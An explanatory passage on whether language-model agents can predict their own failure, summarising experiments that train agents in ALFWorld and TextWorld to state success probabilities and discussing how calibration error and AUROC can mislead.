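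### Which task will fail, and which attempt

An agent could predict its success well because it knows which tasks it tends to fail, or because it can tell that the current attempt is going badly. The first kind of knowledge is enough for deciding whether to start a task, but a supervisor deciding whether to abandon an attempt and try again needs the second.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated the two by having an agent attempt each task several times. The agent, Qwen2.5 7B, worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which it chose one action at a time. With each action it stated its chance of completing the whole task, and its training reward included a Brier term that scored these predictions against the final outcome. Four versions of the reward gave similar results.

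ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the drop came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) shows that an agent's confidence scores can have a low ECE without distinguishing its successes from its failures. After recalibration, the log-probabilities of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had an ECE of 0.006 on Bash command-line tasks, but an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance.

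AUROC over all steps can also mislead. Long attempts usually fail, so a high step count is a sign of failure. In Hathidara's experiment, ranking steps only by how early they came predicted success at least as well as the trained agent's confidence. Within the first three steps, where that ranking is no better than chance, training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

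That improvement came mainly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task over the same three steps, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, which was not a significant improvement. In TextWorld, another text-based environment, training raised this same-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13), but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.
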